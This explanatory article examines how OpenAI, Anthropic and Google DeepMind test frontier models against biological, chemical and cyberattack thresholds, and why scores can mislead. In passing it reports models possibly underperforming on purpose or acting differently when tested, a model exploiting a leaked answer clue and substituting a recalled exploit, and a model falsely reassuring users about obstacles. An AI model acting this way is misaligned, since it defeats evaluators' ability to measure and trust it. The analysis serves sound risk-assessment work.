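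OpenAI concluded from these results that it should treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Under the April 2025 framework, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, which weighs them with all the other evidence. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It has no majority rule or other formula for split results, so a count of two instead of three might well have led to the same decision.

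### Why low and high scores count differently

OpenAI did not claim to have shown that Astra could help a novice make a weapon. Its May 2026 governance framework says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not establish that the model has it. This is because the tests look for abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for the harm. For example, if novices need troubleshooting help to succeed, a model that is bad at troubleshooting will not enable them to make a weapon, but even with a model that is good at it, they may fail because they lack materials, manual skill or patience.

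Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 models really could give novices dangerous help and 80 could not. Of the 20 dangerous models, 19 score above the indicative threshold. So do 40 of the 80 harmless ones, because answering written questions is easier than helping somebody in a laboratory. Only one of the 41 models with low scores is dangerous, so a low score cuts the probability of danger from 20% to about 2%. Among the 59 models with high scores, 19 are dangerous, so a high score raises the probability only to about 32%.

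Several high scores provide less evidence than they seem to when the tests are similar. All four of Astra's tests measure written knowledge of laboratory work. If such knowledge is a poor predictor of how much the model would help someone in practice, all four scores could be misleading for the same reason.

A low score is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely get one. A dangerous model can score low if testers do not draw out its full ability, if it underperforms on purpose, or if the developer has misidentified what holds attackers back. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better prompts and tools. A low score that justifies a release today can therefore be out of date in six months.

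### When "cannot rule out" is enough

High scores do not show that a model is dangerous, but they prevent its developer from saying that it is safe. The developer could add safeguards while looking for better evidence, or wait for that evidence first. OpenAI has added safeguards without waiting, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

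The case for requiring safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate biology questions, while missing ones could contribute to mass deaths. Nobody can recall advice that a model has already given. The studies that would settle whether a model is dangerous also take far longer than the gap between releases, so a rule that demanded proof would in practice mean releasing models before finding out.

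OpenAI applied this reasoning in 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a system that can use websites and software for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the launch as High and activated the matching safeguards. The stricter controls on Astra in August 2026 were based on the same reasoning. Several weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

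One of Google DeepMind's thresholds uses the same logic. A model reaches the company's lower tracked level for misalignment when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. The company gives itself more discretion over its critical levels. An alert prompts an investigation, after which the company may conclude that the model remains below the threshold, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

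The precautionary rule becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model scores above the experts, the tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and every model is High by default. The label then covers both models that help novices slightly and models that help them a great deal. Moving a model back below the threshold would require a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory study in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra.

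## What can make a test score misleading

A developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards if its test score is too low, or restrict a model without good reason if the score is too high. OpenAI and Anthropic have published examples of misleading scores from their own recent tests, including several tests they have since dropped or may drop.

### Weak elicitation

A model can score badly because its testers didn't set it up properly. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes easily fixed problems, such as poor prompts or faulty tools, from limits that some attackers could overcome and from real gaps in ability. It advises testers to match their effort to what the attackers they have in mind could realistically achieve. A sophisticated group might retrain the model to remove its refusals, while an amateur would depend on common tools and tricks.

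Refusals are the most obvious cause of low scores, and testers usually address them by using helpful-only models. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the results of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, in several kinds of biology test. Some of the scores it reported came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, and Anthropic suspected that it was a somewhat weaker scientific assistant than the final model. Anthropic kept its conclusions but said that these concerns modestly reduced its confidence in them.

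OpenAI ran both the usual version of Astra and a helpful-only version on three newer biology tests. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither version came close to an indicative threshold. On one test, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore do not explain Astra's low scores on these tests.

Refusals can also change between versions of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of Astra's successor that rarely refused the requests in one biology test. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants shared an underlying model, so a low score from the second would have reflected its refusals, not its ability.

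A score also depends on the tools and computing budget the model is given. A model with internet access or scientific software may succeed at a task it fails without them, and a model with more time can check its work or try again. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. The standard version allowed two hours and one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A second version allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and included eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version. The standard version alone would therefore have understated what the model could do, though the comparison does not show which changes helped, because Anthropic made all three at once.

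Larger budgets cost money, and developers sometimes cut them. OpenAI runs PostTrainBench, an AI-research test, with five hours for each task instead of ten. A fixed budget may also suit one model better than another. Mythos 5.1 seemed to Anthropic somewhat more useful than Claude Opus 5 for diagnosing problems in the company's research systems. But Mythos scored slightly worse on a test of that work, possibly because it ran shorter investigations with the same budget.

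OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound because better tools can raise a model's score after the test. For example, if a model scores 45 on a test with an indicative threshold of 50, and better tools usually add eight points over the following six months, the model would then cross the threshold without any change to its weights. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a buffer for such improvements, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time and setting a date for retesting.

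Models can also recognise tests and may perform differently in them, which weakens the reassurance that a low score gives.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the strongest models score so high that it can no longer separate them. If one model gets 98% and its successor gets 99%, both scores may be accurate, but the successor could be slightly better or far better. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired two cyber tests for this reason and was considering retiring two biology tests. It also retired two other biology tests because of design problems.

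| Test | Used to look for | Status in September 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag (internal) | High cyber capability | Retired | Saturated |
| CVE-Bench | High cyber capability | Retired | Saturated |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High biological capability | May be retired | Possibly saturated |
| TroubleshootingBench | High biological capability | May be retired | Possibly approaching saturation |
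| Protein binding prediction | Critical biological capability | Retired | The test setup revealed part of the answer |
| DNA sequence design | Critical biological capability | Retired | Another AI model's predictions served as the correct answers |

TroubleshootingBench is a less obvious case, since Astra's raw score on it was only 48%. But a test can stop separating strong models long before they reach 100%, for example if the remaining questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. OpenAI had already raised doubts about both laboratory tests when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, yet it counted both towards Astra's High rating. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model and was published eight weeks after the Astra card, still lists TroubleshootingBench. Keeping an old test lets a company compare models over time,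 but a high score on it becomes less informative.

Developers usually replace saturated tests with harder ones, which may not last long either. OpenAI added SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, in the Astra card. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The test clearly separates those two models but leaves almost no room to measure a better one. Developers can also replace only part of a test. OpenAI kept the most informative problems from a set of 2024 data-science competitions and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026.

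Sometimes a different measure is enough to tell recent models apart. In its RNA test, Anthropic found that the median quality of a model's designs separated recent models better than the quality of its single best design. For AI research, the company has largely given up on its older automated tests. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model. It said it had become less confident in its assessment of this risk, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

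### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem.

Astra's score on ExploitBench is probably misleading. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and a model must turn each one into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the given flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. Another test, ExploitGym, guards against such substitutions by counting an attack only if an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw.

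The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% score among the model's achievements without mentioning contamination. A reader would need the system card to find the contamination warning.

To test Astra on flaws it could not have seen in training, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took full control of the target much more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. Contamination may have helped Astra reach 100% on the original test, but it does not explain Astra's lead over Sol. Later models may train on data that includes the newer flaws, which would contaminate the new version too.

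Unpublished data gives better protection against a model having seen the answers in training. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied Anthropic with unpublished sequences for its RNA test and for another on the protein shells of viruses. In a test on a well-studied human protein, OpenAI gave the model about half of a set of unpublished measurements and asked it to predict the rest. As an extra precaution, OpenAI excluded well-studied variants from the measurements to be predicted.

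*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer OpenAI test called Bio-Probe. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely it is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Because the results were private, the model is unlikely to be recalling them, but chance affects the score more in such a small set, and outsiders cannot check the questions.

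Keeping test questions private does not help if a developer trains a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. In findings that Anthropic published in its system card, METR found Mythos 5.1 markedly better than Anthropic's other recent models at training a small language model quickly. METR also thought it plausible that the models' training had focused on similar tasks. In that case, the skill would be real but narrower than the score suggests.

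### Faults in the test

Some tests mislead because of a design mistake. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired, the model received five candidate proteins and had to predict which would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the designers withheld that fact from the model. However, the name of one variable in the test included "single_true", and some versions of the model from earlier in training inferred from it that there was only one right answer. OpenAI discovered this by analysing transcripts of the models' work.

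A clue that only one protein is correct can raise scores. If a model gets credit only if it names the right protein and no others, the clue lets it score about 20% by guessing, and the indicative threshold was 30%. Yet the released Astra scored 0%, while Sol, a weaker model, had scored 7.6%. This suggests that the score may have depended on something besides biology, such as how many proteins the model chose to name.

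The DNA design test scored each design using a specialised AI model's predictions, without checking them in a laboratory. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a strong model was improving at biology or copying the specialised model's mistakes, so it moved to tests based on laboratory results.

Faults in a test can also make scores too low. When OpenAI reviewed OPQA, an older test for AI self-improvement, it found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. In SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, the public marking program could not reliably identify what caused each flaw, and its errors limited how high scores could go. OpenAI had an AI agent examine the causes instead, and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

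Anthropic plans to drop an automated biology test of whether a model can design DNA that passes screening by companies that make DNA to order. The test's marking may reject some workable designs and accept others that would not function biologically.

### The gap between a test and the real task

Even an accurate score on a sound test can be a poor guide to the danger, because developers often have to test something safer and simpler than the harm itself. For one of its new biology tests, OpenAI used an existing set of academic experiments on viruses that could not reproduce, and for another it used viruses that infect bacteria, not people. OpenAI acknowledges that both tasks are less relevant to the threat than the design work they stand in for, but argues that poor performance on a narrow prediction task can still suggest limited ability at open-ended design.

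A real project also has many steps. If a model gives correct advice on 90% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that all its advice on a ten-step project is right is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. An experienced person can catch the errors and recover, but a novice may not notice them.

In Anthropic's work with Mythos 5.1, the model scored 58% on SecureBio's virology test, far above the expert average. Yet reviewers who worked with it on longer tasks found that some of its figures were guesses and others were wrong by about a factor of ten. It also reassured users that practical obstacles were not a problem, until they challenged it. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. The model's help was therefore least reliable for people without expertise, the group that the threshold for known weapons covers.

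Most automated tests need a clear measure of success so that a computer can mark them, which favours the kind of work models do best. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong on tasks with frequent, objective feedback but below expert level on tasks that needed judgement and open-ended reasoning. METR suspected that much real AI research offers less feedback than such tests do.

Test scores can also understate a model's danger. Anthropic warns that short tests of particular skills may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. For example, a model could help a team read, plan and analyse data faster without scoring much higher on any single biology test.

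### Other evidence

Besides doing its own deep dives, OpenAI consults specialists and uses longer evaluations by outside groups. It also considers how sound the tests are when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Some newer tests try to resemble practical work more closely without the volunteers a laboratory study needs. Turner describes one by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used for each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which results mattered to the decision.

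Human judgement can be unreliable too. When chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0, according to Anthropic. With so few experts, one person's rating can change the overall conclusion.

Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its researchers comes from daily use inside the company. Such evidence avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but it is available only for dangers that resemble the company's ordinary work, so it can't show whether a model would help someone build weapons.

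Outside testers are more independent but have little time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. In that time, testers can try only some of the prompts, tools and longer runs that might raise a model's score.

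## Tests for chemical and biological weapons risk

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The upper one concerns novel weapons, which very few people today have the expertise to make. Google DeepMind uses a single critical level.

| Company | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
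|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Critical: the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and use it | CB-2: the model can stand in for scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
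| Google DeepMind | One critical level, for help to attackers with low to medium resources, and a lower tracked level | No separate level |

A model may help a novice a great deal by patiently explaining what any specialist knows, but to help a well-funded team it has to offer something that the team's own scientists cannot. A model can therefore be well past the threshold for helping novices and still short of the one for helping well-funded teams. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in that position, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos 5.1.

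The upper thresholds do not match exactly. OpenAI's includes a model that does all the engineering itself, while Anthropic's applies to a model that a human team uses in place of a specialist. Google DeepMind's wording seems to exclude a model that would help only well-funded experts.

### Why developers use biology to judge chemistry

Chemical and biological weapons share a category because a model would contribute to both in much the same way, by supplying knowledge that an attacker lacks. The same safeguards can also interfere with requests for help with either.

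Biological weapons can do harm on a larger scale than chemical weapons because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people it first infects. OpenAI therefore prioritizes biology tests and uses their results to place a model in its combined biological and chemical category. Anthropic also focused on biological weapons first because of their potential consequences.

OpenAI used eight automated tests to classify Astra, four for the High threshold and four for Critical, and none of them covers chemistry. This does little harm in practice at the High threshold. Astra's biology results made it High for the whole category, so safeguards against chemical weapons are required whether or not Astra would be much help in making one. The method would fail with a model that scored low in biology but was dangerous in chemistry. The automated tests for Critical could not reveal such a model, because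 they place Astra below that threshold on biology alone.

Using one science as an indicator for the other also assumes that a model's abilities in biology and chemistry rise together. This is plausible, since better reasoning and use of scientific papers help in any laboratory subject, but a few chemistry tests could check the assumption.

Anthropic has only a little direct evidence on chemistry. All the automated tests in its system card for Mythos 5.1 are biological. For chemistry, Anthropic reports the three conflicting expert ratings described earlier: two at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist (3 on the company's scale) and one of 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time.

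Two of the three chemists therefore rated the model's help above the typical biologist's rating. Three people are too few to prove much, but their ratings do not support treating a biology result as a safe upper limit for chemistry. The CB-2 threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's closing argument that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it refers only to the research behind novel biological weapons.

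### Question sets and expert ratings

Question sets have supplied much of the published evidence on biological risk. In the model cards that Epoch AI reviewed for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers them the only kind of evaluation that outsiders can easily compare over time and between companies. For the other kinds, companies published too little for readers to work out what a model's performance meant.

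Companies that use the same test may set different thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology test, but Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%. The difference no longer affects the leading models, which score far above both figures. Two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, scored 55% and 59%, about the same as Mythos 5.1.

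Anthropic also uses two longer tasks about known biological weapons, in which the model has to carry a complex plan through from start to finish. It developed the tasks with SecureBio and two consultancies, Deloitte and Signature Science. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. Because Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether any model does, it treats the model as CB-1 and applies the matching safeguards. It did the same with the earlier Claude Opus 4, when rising scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. The CB-1 label is therefore a precaution, like OpenAI's High rating for Astra.

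In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey challenge the importance of the hands-on laboratory know-how that OpenAI tests for. They argue that safety assessments that rely on it, and on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security. If they are right, a model that does badly on OpenAI's laboratory questions could still be dangerous. Astra's rating would not change, because it did well enough to be rated High.

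Expert red-teaming covers more than a question set can, because experts work through a whole scenario with the model, ask follow-up questions, and judge whether the result would be useful. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, the experts found it very reliable for reviewing scientific literature and rated the scenarios they produced with it as largely feasible. None gave it the top rating, that of a world-leading expert, which Anthropic notes no expert has yet given any model. The biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower.

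These ratings are hard to interpret because the answers depend partly on the expert's own skill. A specialist who knows how to frame a question may get a good answer that a novice would never reach. The specialist may also be unimpressed by that answer, having already known most of it. An expert's rating suits the upper threshold, which is about helping experts, better than the lower one.

### Trials that compare people with and without a model

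A controlled uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the lower threshold describes. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model. This prevents the keener or more skilled volunteers from ending up mostly in one group, so a large difference in success between the groups probably comes from the model.

A trial needs many participants to measure uplift precisely. In a hypothetical trial with 30 people in each group, 6 succeed without the model (20%) and 9 succeed with it (30%), an apparent uplift of 10 percentage points. But the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 12 points to plus 32, so the model might hinder people or might more than double their success rate. With 300 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 3 and 17 points. A company that set its danger level at 20 points could then be fairly confident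 that the model was below it.

A trial may find no significant difference because the model gives novices little help, or because the trial was too small to detect the help it gives. A very hard task can also hide a difference, because the groups will look alike if almost nobody in either one succeeds. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting the stages each person completes, but then they have to decide how much partial progress matters.

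OpenAI lists earlier laboratory uplift studies among its evidence on Astra, and Anthropic includes uplift trials in its evidence on Mythos 5.1. Neither system card gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so readers cannot tell whether uplift was small or the trials were unable to detect it. Anthropic may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it thinks the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

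Anthropic ran a planning exercise with Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The exercise was meant to test whether generalists with a strong model could match specialists. This is close to what CB-2 describes, but applied to a defensive problem.

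The generalist teams scored only slightly lower than the specialist teams. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists were still better at noticing small technical problems.

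However, Anthropic reports no teams that worked without the model, so the exercise was not an uplift trial. If generalists would have come close to specialists without Mythos 5.1, the model did little to narrow the gap. The participants thought they needed the model, which is some evidence against this, but people are not very good at judging what they would have managed without a tool they have just used. Five teams are also too few to put much weight on a small difference in scores.

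Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes some of the results. The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

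Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the graders' estimate for Mythos 5.2 implies that the teams worked roughly seven times as fast with the model. That would be a large effect, but the graders guessed how long the work would have taken and did not time anyone doing it. No submission in these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so saving time does not mean that a team produced a workable plan.

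### OpenAI's tests for novel weapons

OpenAI relies on four tests for the Critical threshold. In each, a model predicts the results of biological experiments that stand in for more dangerous work. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model on three of the tests, and for those the table gives the better of the two scores.

| Subject of the test | How OpenAI scores it | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
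|---|---|---|---|
| Protein function, first test | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.60 |
| Protein function, second test | Share of variation explained | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Interaction between viruses and their hosts | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution over time | Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra fell short on all four tests. It came closest on the first, which measures how well the model's ranking of the items matches their true order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Astra did no better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. Astra scored 0.40 on the second test, up from Sol's 0.30, and 0.45 on the third, up from 0.43.

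On the fourth test, the model assigns probabilities to possible changes, and its error is larger when it gave low probabilities to the changes that happened. The scale is logarithmic, so a small difference in error can mean a large difference in probability. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over the changes, as is usual, the gap of 3.18 means that Astra gave the real outcomes about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the threshold.

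The thresholds for the four prediction tests have a weaker basis than those for the High tests. For the High tests, OpenAI could see how well human experts did on the same questions, but it reports no human scores for the prediction tests. It set three of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for one of them. It based the threshold for the first protein test on guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set and expects to change them. If it had chosen 0.50 for the first test, Astra and Sol would both have been above it.

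Anthropic sets its threshold differently. Dyno Therapeutics, which developed OpenAI's first protein test, helped Anthropic with a related one. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model's own reasoning beats a simple use of a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 passed that mark. In OpenAI's version, the same free model scored 0.288, less than half the threshold. A model could therefore easily pass at one company and fail at the other. These results can't be used to rank Astra against Mythos 5.1, because the companies give their models different data and score them differently.

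OpenAI concluded that Astra should keep its High safeguards and did not need Critical ones. The low scores support that conclusion to the extent that a model would have to be good at this kind of prediction to develop a novel weapon. They are less informative about the rest of the threshold, because none of the four tests requires a model to come up with an original idea, which OpenAI also considers important for reaching Critical. The tests also don't show whether a model could complete a whole project by itself. OpenAI is working with outside specialists to cover more of the ways a model might become dangerous.

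### What SecureBio found

SecureBio tested several versions of Astra before its release, including a helpful-only one, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. For the capability tests, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous conversations. SecureBio used written questions, longer tasks that the model carried out alone, and manual checks by its staff.

The written tests showed little overall progress since Sol. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test and 57.7% on a newer version, the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on each. On a test about human pathogens, it scored 65.9%, just below Sol's 66.5%. It did clearly worse on a fourth question set, with 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%. These percentages leave out the questions that Astra refused, so they could be too high if it tended to refuse the hardest ones, or too low if it tended to refuse the easiest.

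Astra improved more on tasks that required it to work independently. In one test, a model has to rebuild specialised biological AI models from the papers that describe them. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the performance reported in the original papers, and Sol reached 69% on the same six tasks. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models to complete its protein design task within the time and computing limits.

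Six tasks are a small sample, but the result is relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold because one way a model can cross it is by doing the work without human help. A developer that looked only at question sets would have concluded that Astra was about as capable as Sol in biology. SecureBio's results suggest that Astra has little more knowledge than Sol but can do more with it. The summary includes no verdict from SecureBio on whether Astra had reached either threshold, so OpenAI made that judgement.

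### Why Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model did not reach the upper threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company therefore distinguishes such help from replacing a scarce specialist, which it believes the model cannot do.

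Mythos 5.1 did well on the automated tests for CB-2. On the RNA test, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, whom Dyno had tested since 2018. The model beat at least three quarters of them at designing sequences and at least nine tenths at predicting results. One of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that job market on this kind of work.

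Anthropic regards such results as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient, so its decision depended on what people found when they worked with the model. It gave four weaknesses as disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to arrive at the same design however they asked.
- It accepted the user's way of framing a problem without challenging it, and it was too optimistic about plans.
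- It almost never invented references, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found.
- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were and proposed plans that ignored the limits it had been told about.

Anthropic reported that better prompting and tools reduced some of these problems, but that the lack of new ideas persisted. For the first time, the company asked its own science fellows to try a novel-weapon scenario. The model contributed a good deal, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask it useful questions.

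The argument is reasonable, because a model that only experts can use well doesn't remove the need for expertise. But it makes the decision depend on a small number of people. Automatically scored tests no longer distinguish Mythos 5.1 from the experts they were meant to represent, so if the reviewers missed something, no test score would correct them. They may well have missed something, since Anthropic says that even very experienced researchers find it difficult and error-prone to get the most scientific help out of a model. The reviewers also used the weaker helpful-only snapshot, which could make Mythos 5.1 look less dangerous than it is.

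Outside organisations took part in Anthropic's testing, but the system card contains no independent assessment of the overall chemical and biological risk. Anthropic did publish METR's separate findings on autonomy for the same model. For chemical and biological risk, readers have only Anthropic's summary of the unpublished ratings and transcripts. An outside group with access to that material could judge whether it supports the CB-2 decision.

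Later models have led to the same decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Mowshowitz quotes similar language about Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic found very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Some teams in that exercise had trouble with the software around the model, which may partly explain their low feasibility scores.

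Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would. Each new model does slightly better than the last, and Anthropic then judges whether the total improvement has become too much. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. Anthropic could describe beforehand what the reviewers would have to see, such as a generalist team producing a plan that independent graders rated as feasible and new. This would not require a fixed score, which Anthropic could argue would be misleading because Mythos 5.1 beat most of the human experts on the RNA test and still gave unreliable advice.

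Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also notes that the company's policy has a new definition of the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) since the previous risk report. Two findings that a model is below CB-2 are therefore comparable only if Anthropic used the same definition for both.

The decision affected the release less than the two labels suggest. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 broader biological safeguards than it gave its weaker models, including limits on legitimate research that could also serve a weapons project. It sells the same underlying model to the general public as Fable, with strong biology safeguards. For version 5.2, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

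## Tests for cyberattack capability

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's scaling policy has none. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes the obstacles that limit how many attacks people can carry out today, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. Skilled attackers can already do both, but there are few of them and the work takes time.

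The Critical threshold is about what a model can do alone against strong defences. OpenAI gives two conditions, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- The model finds zero-day flaws, which are flaws that a product's makers do not yet know about, and builds working attacks from them. It can do this at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention.
- Someone gives the model a broad goal, and it devises and carries out a complete attack of a new kind against a hardened target.

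A hardened system is one with strong extra protections. The definition sets no minimum strength for them, so people can disagree about whether a particular test target counts.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level if it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. That harm depends on how many attackers would use the model and how well their victims defend themselves, which a test of the model cannot measure. But unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, this definition covers models that only assist human hackers.

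Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills and reports the results in its system cards, but it decides model by model how to respond. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities. Outsiders could not have predicted that restriction from Anthropic's scaling policy, and they cannot tell from the policy what cyber abilities would lead the company to restrict a later model in the same way.

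### From puzzles to real targets

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can score them instantly, and they show whether a model has the individual skills an attack would need. But many are now too easy for the best models. In 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest competitions for human teams, and OpenAI has since retired its own set of puzzles.

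Small, separate tasks can still reveal a weakness. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 22 such tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% in evasion.

Benchmarks on real software are more realistic. ExploitGym has 869 challenges built from known flaws in real programs, and the model must turn each flaw into a working attack. It gives no credit for partial progress, whereas ExploitBench tracks 16 milestones for each flaw and gives credit for each one reached. A model that reached eight milestones on every flaw would score 50% without completing a single attack, so the two benchmarks' scores are not comparable. Both benchmarks describe the flaw to the model, so it doesn't have to find the flaw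 itself.

Irregular's FrontierCyber removes most of that help. It gives the model a security objective against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic setting.

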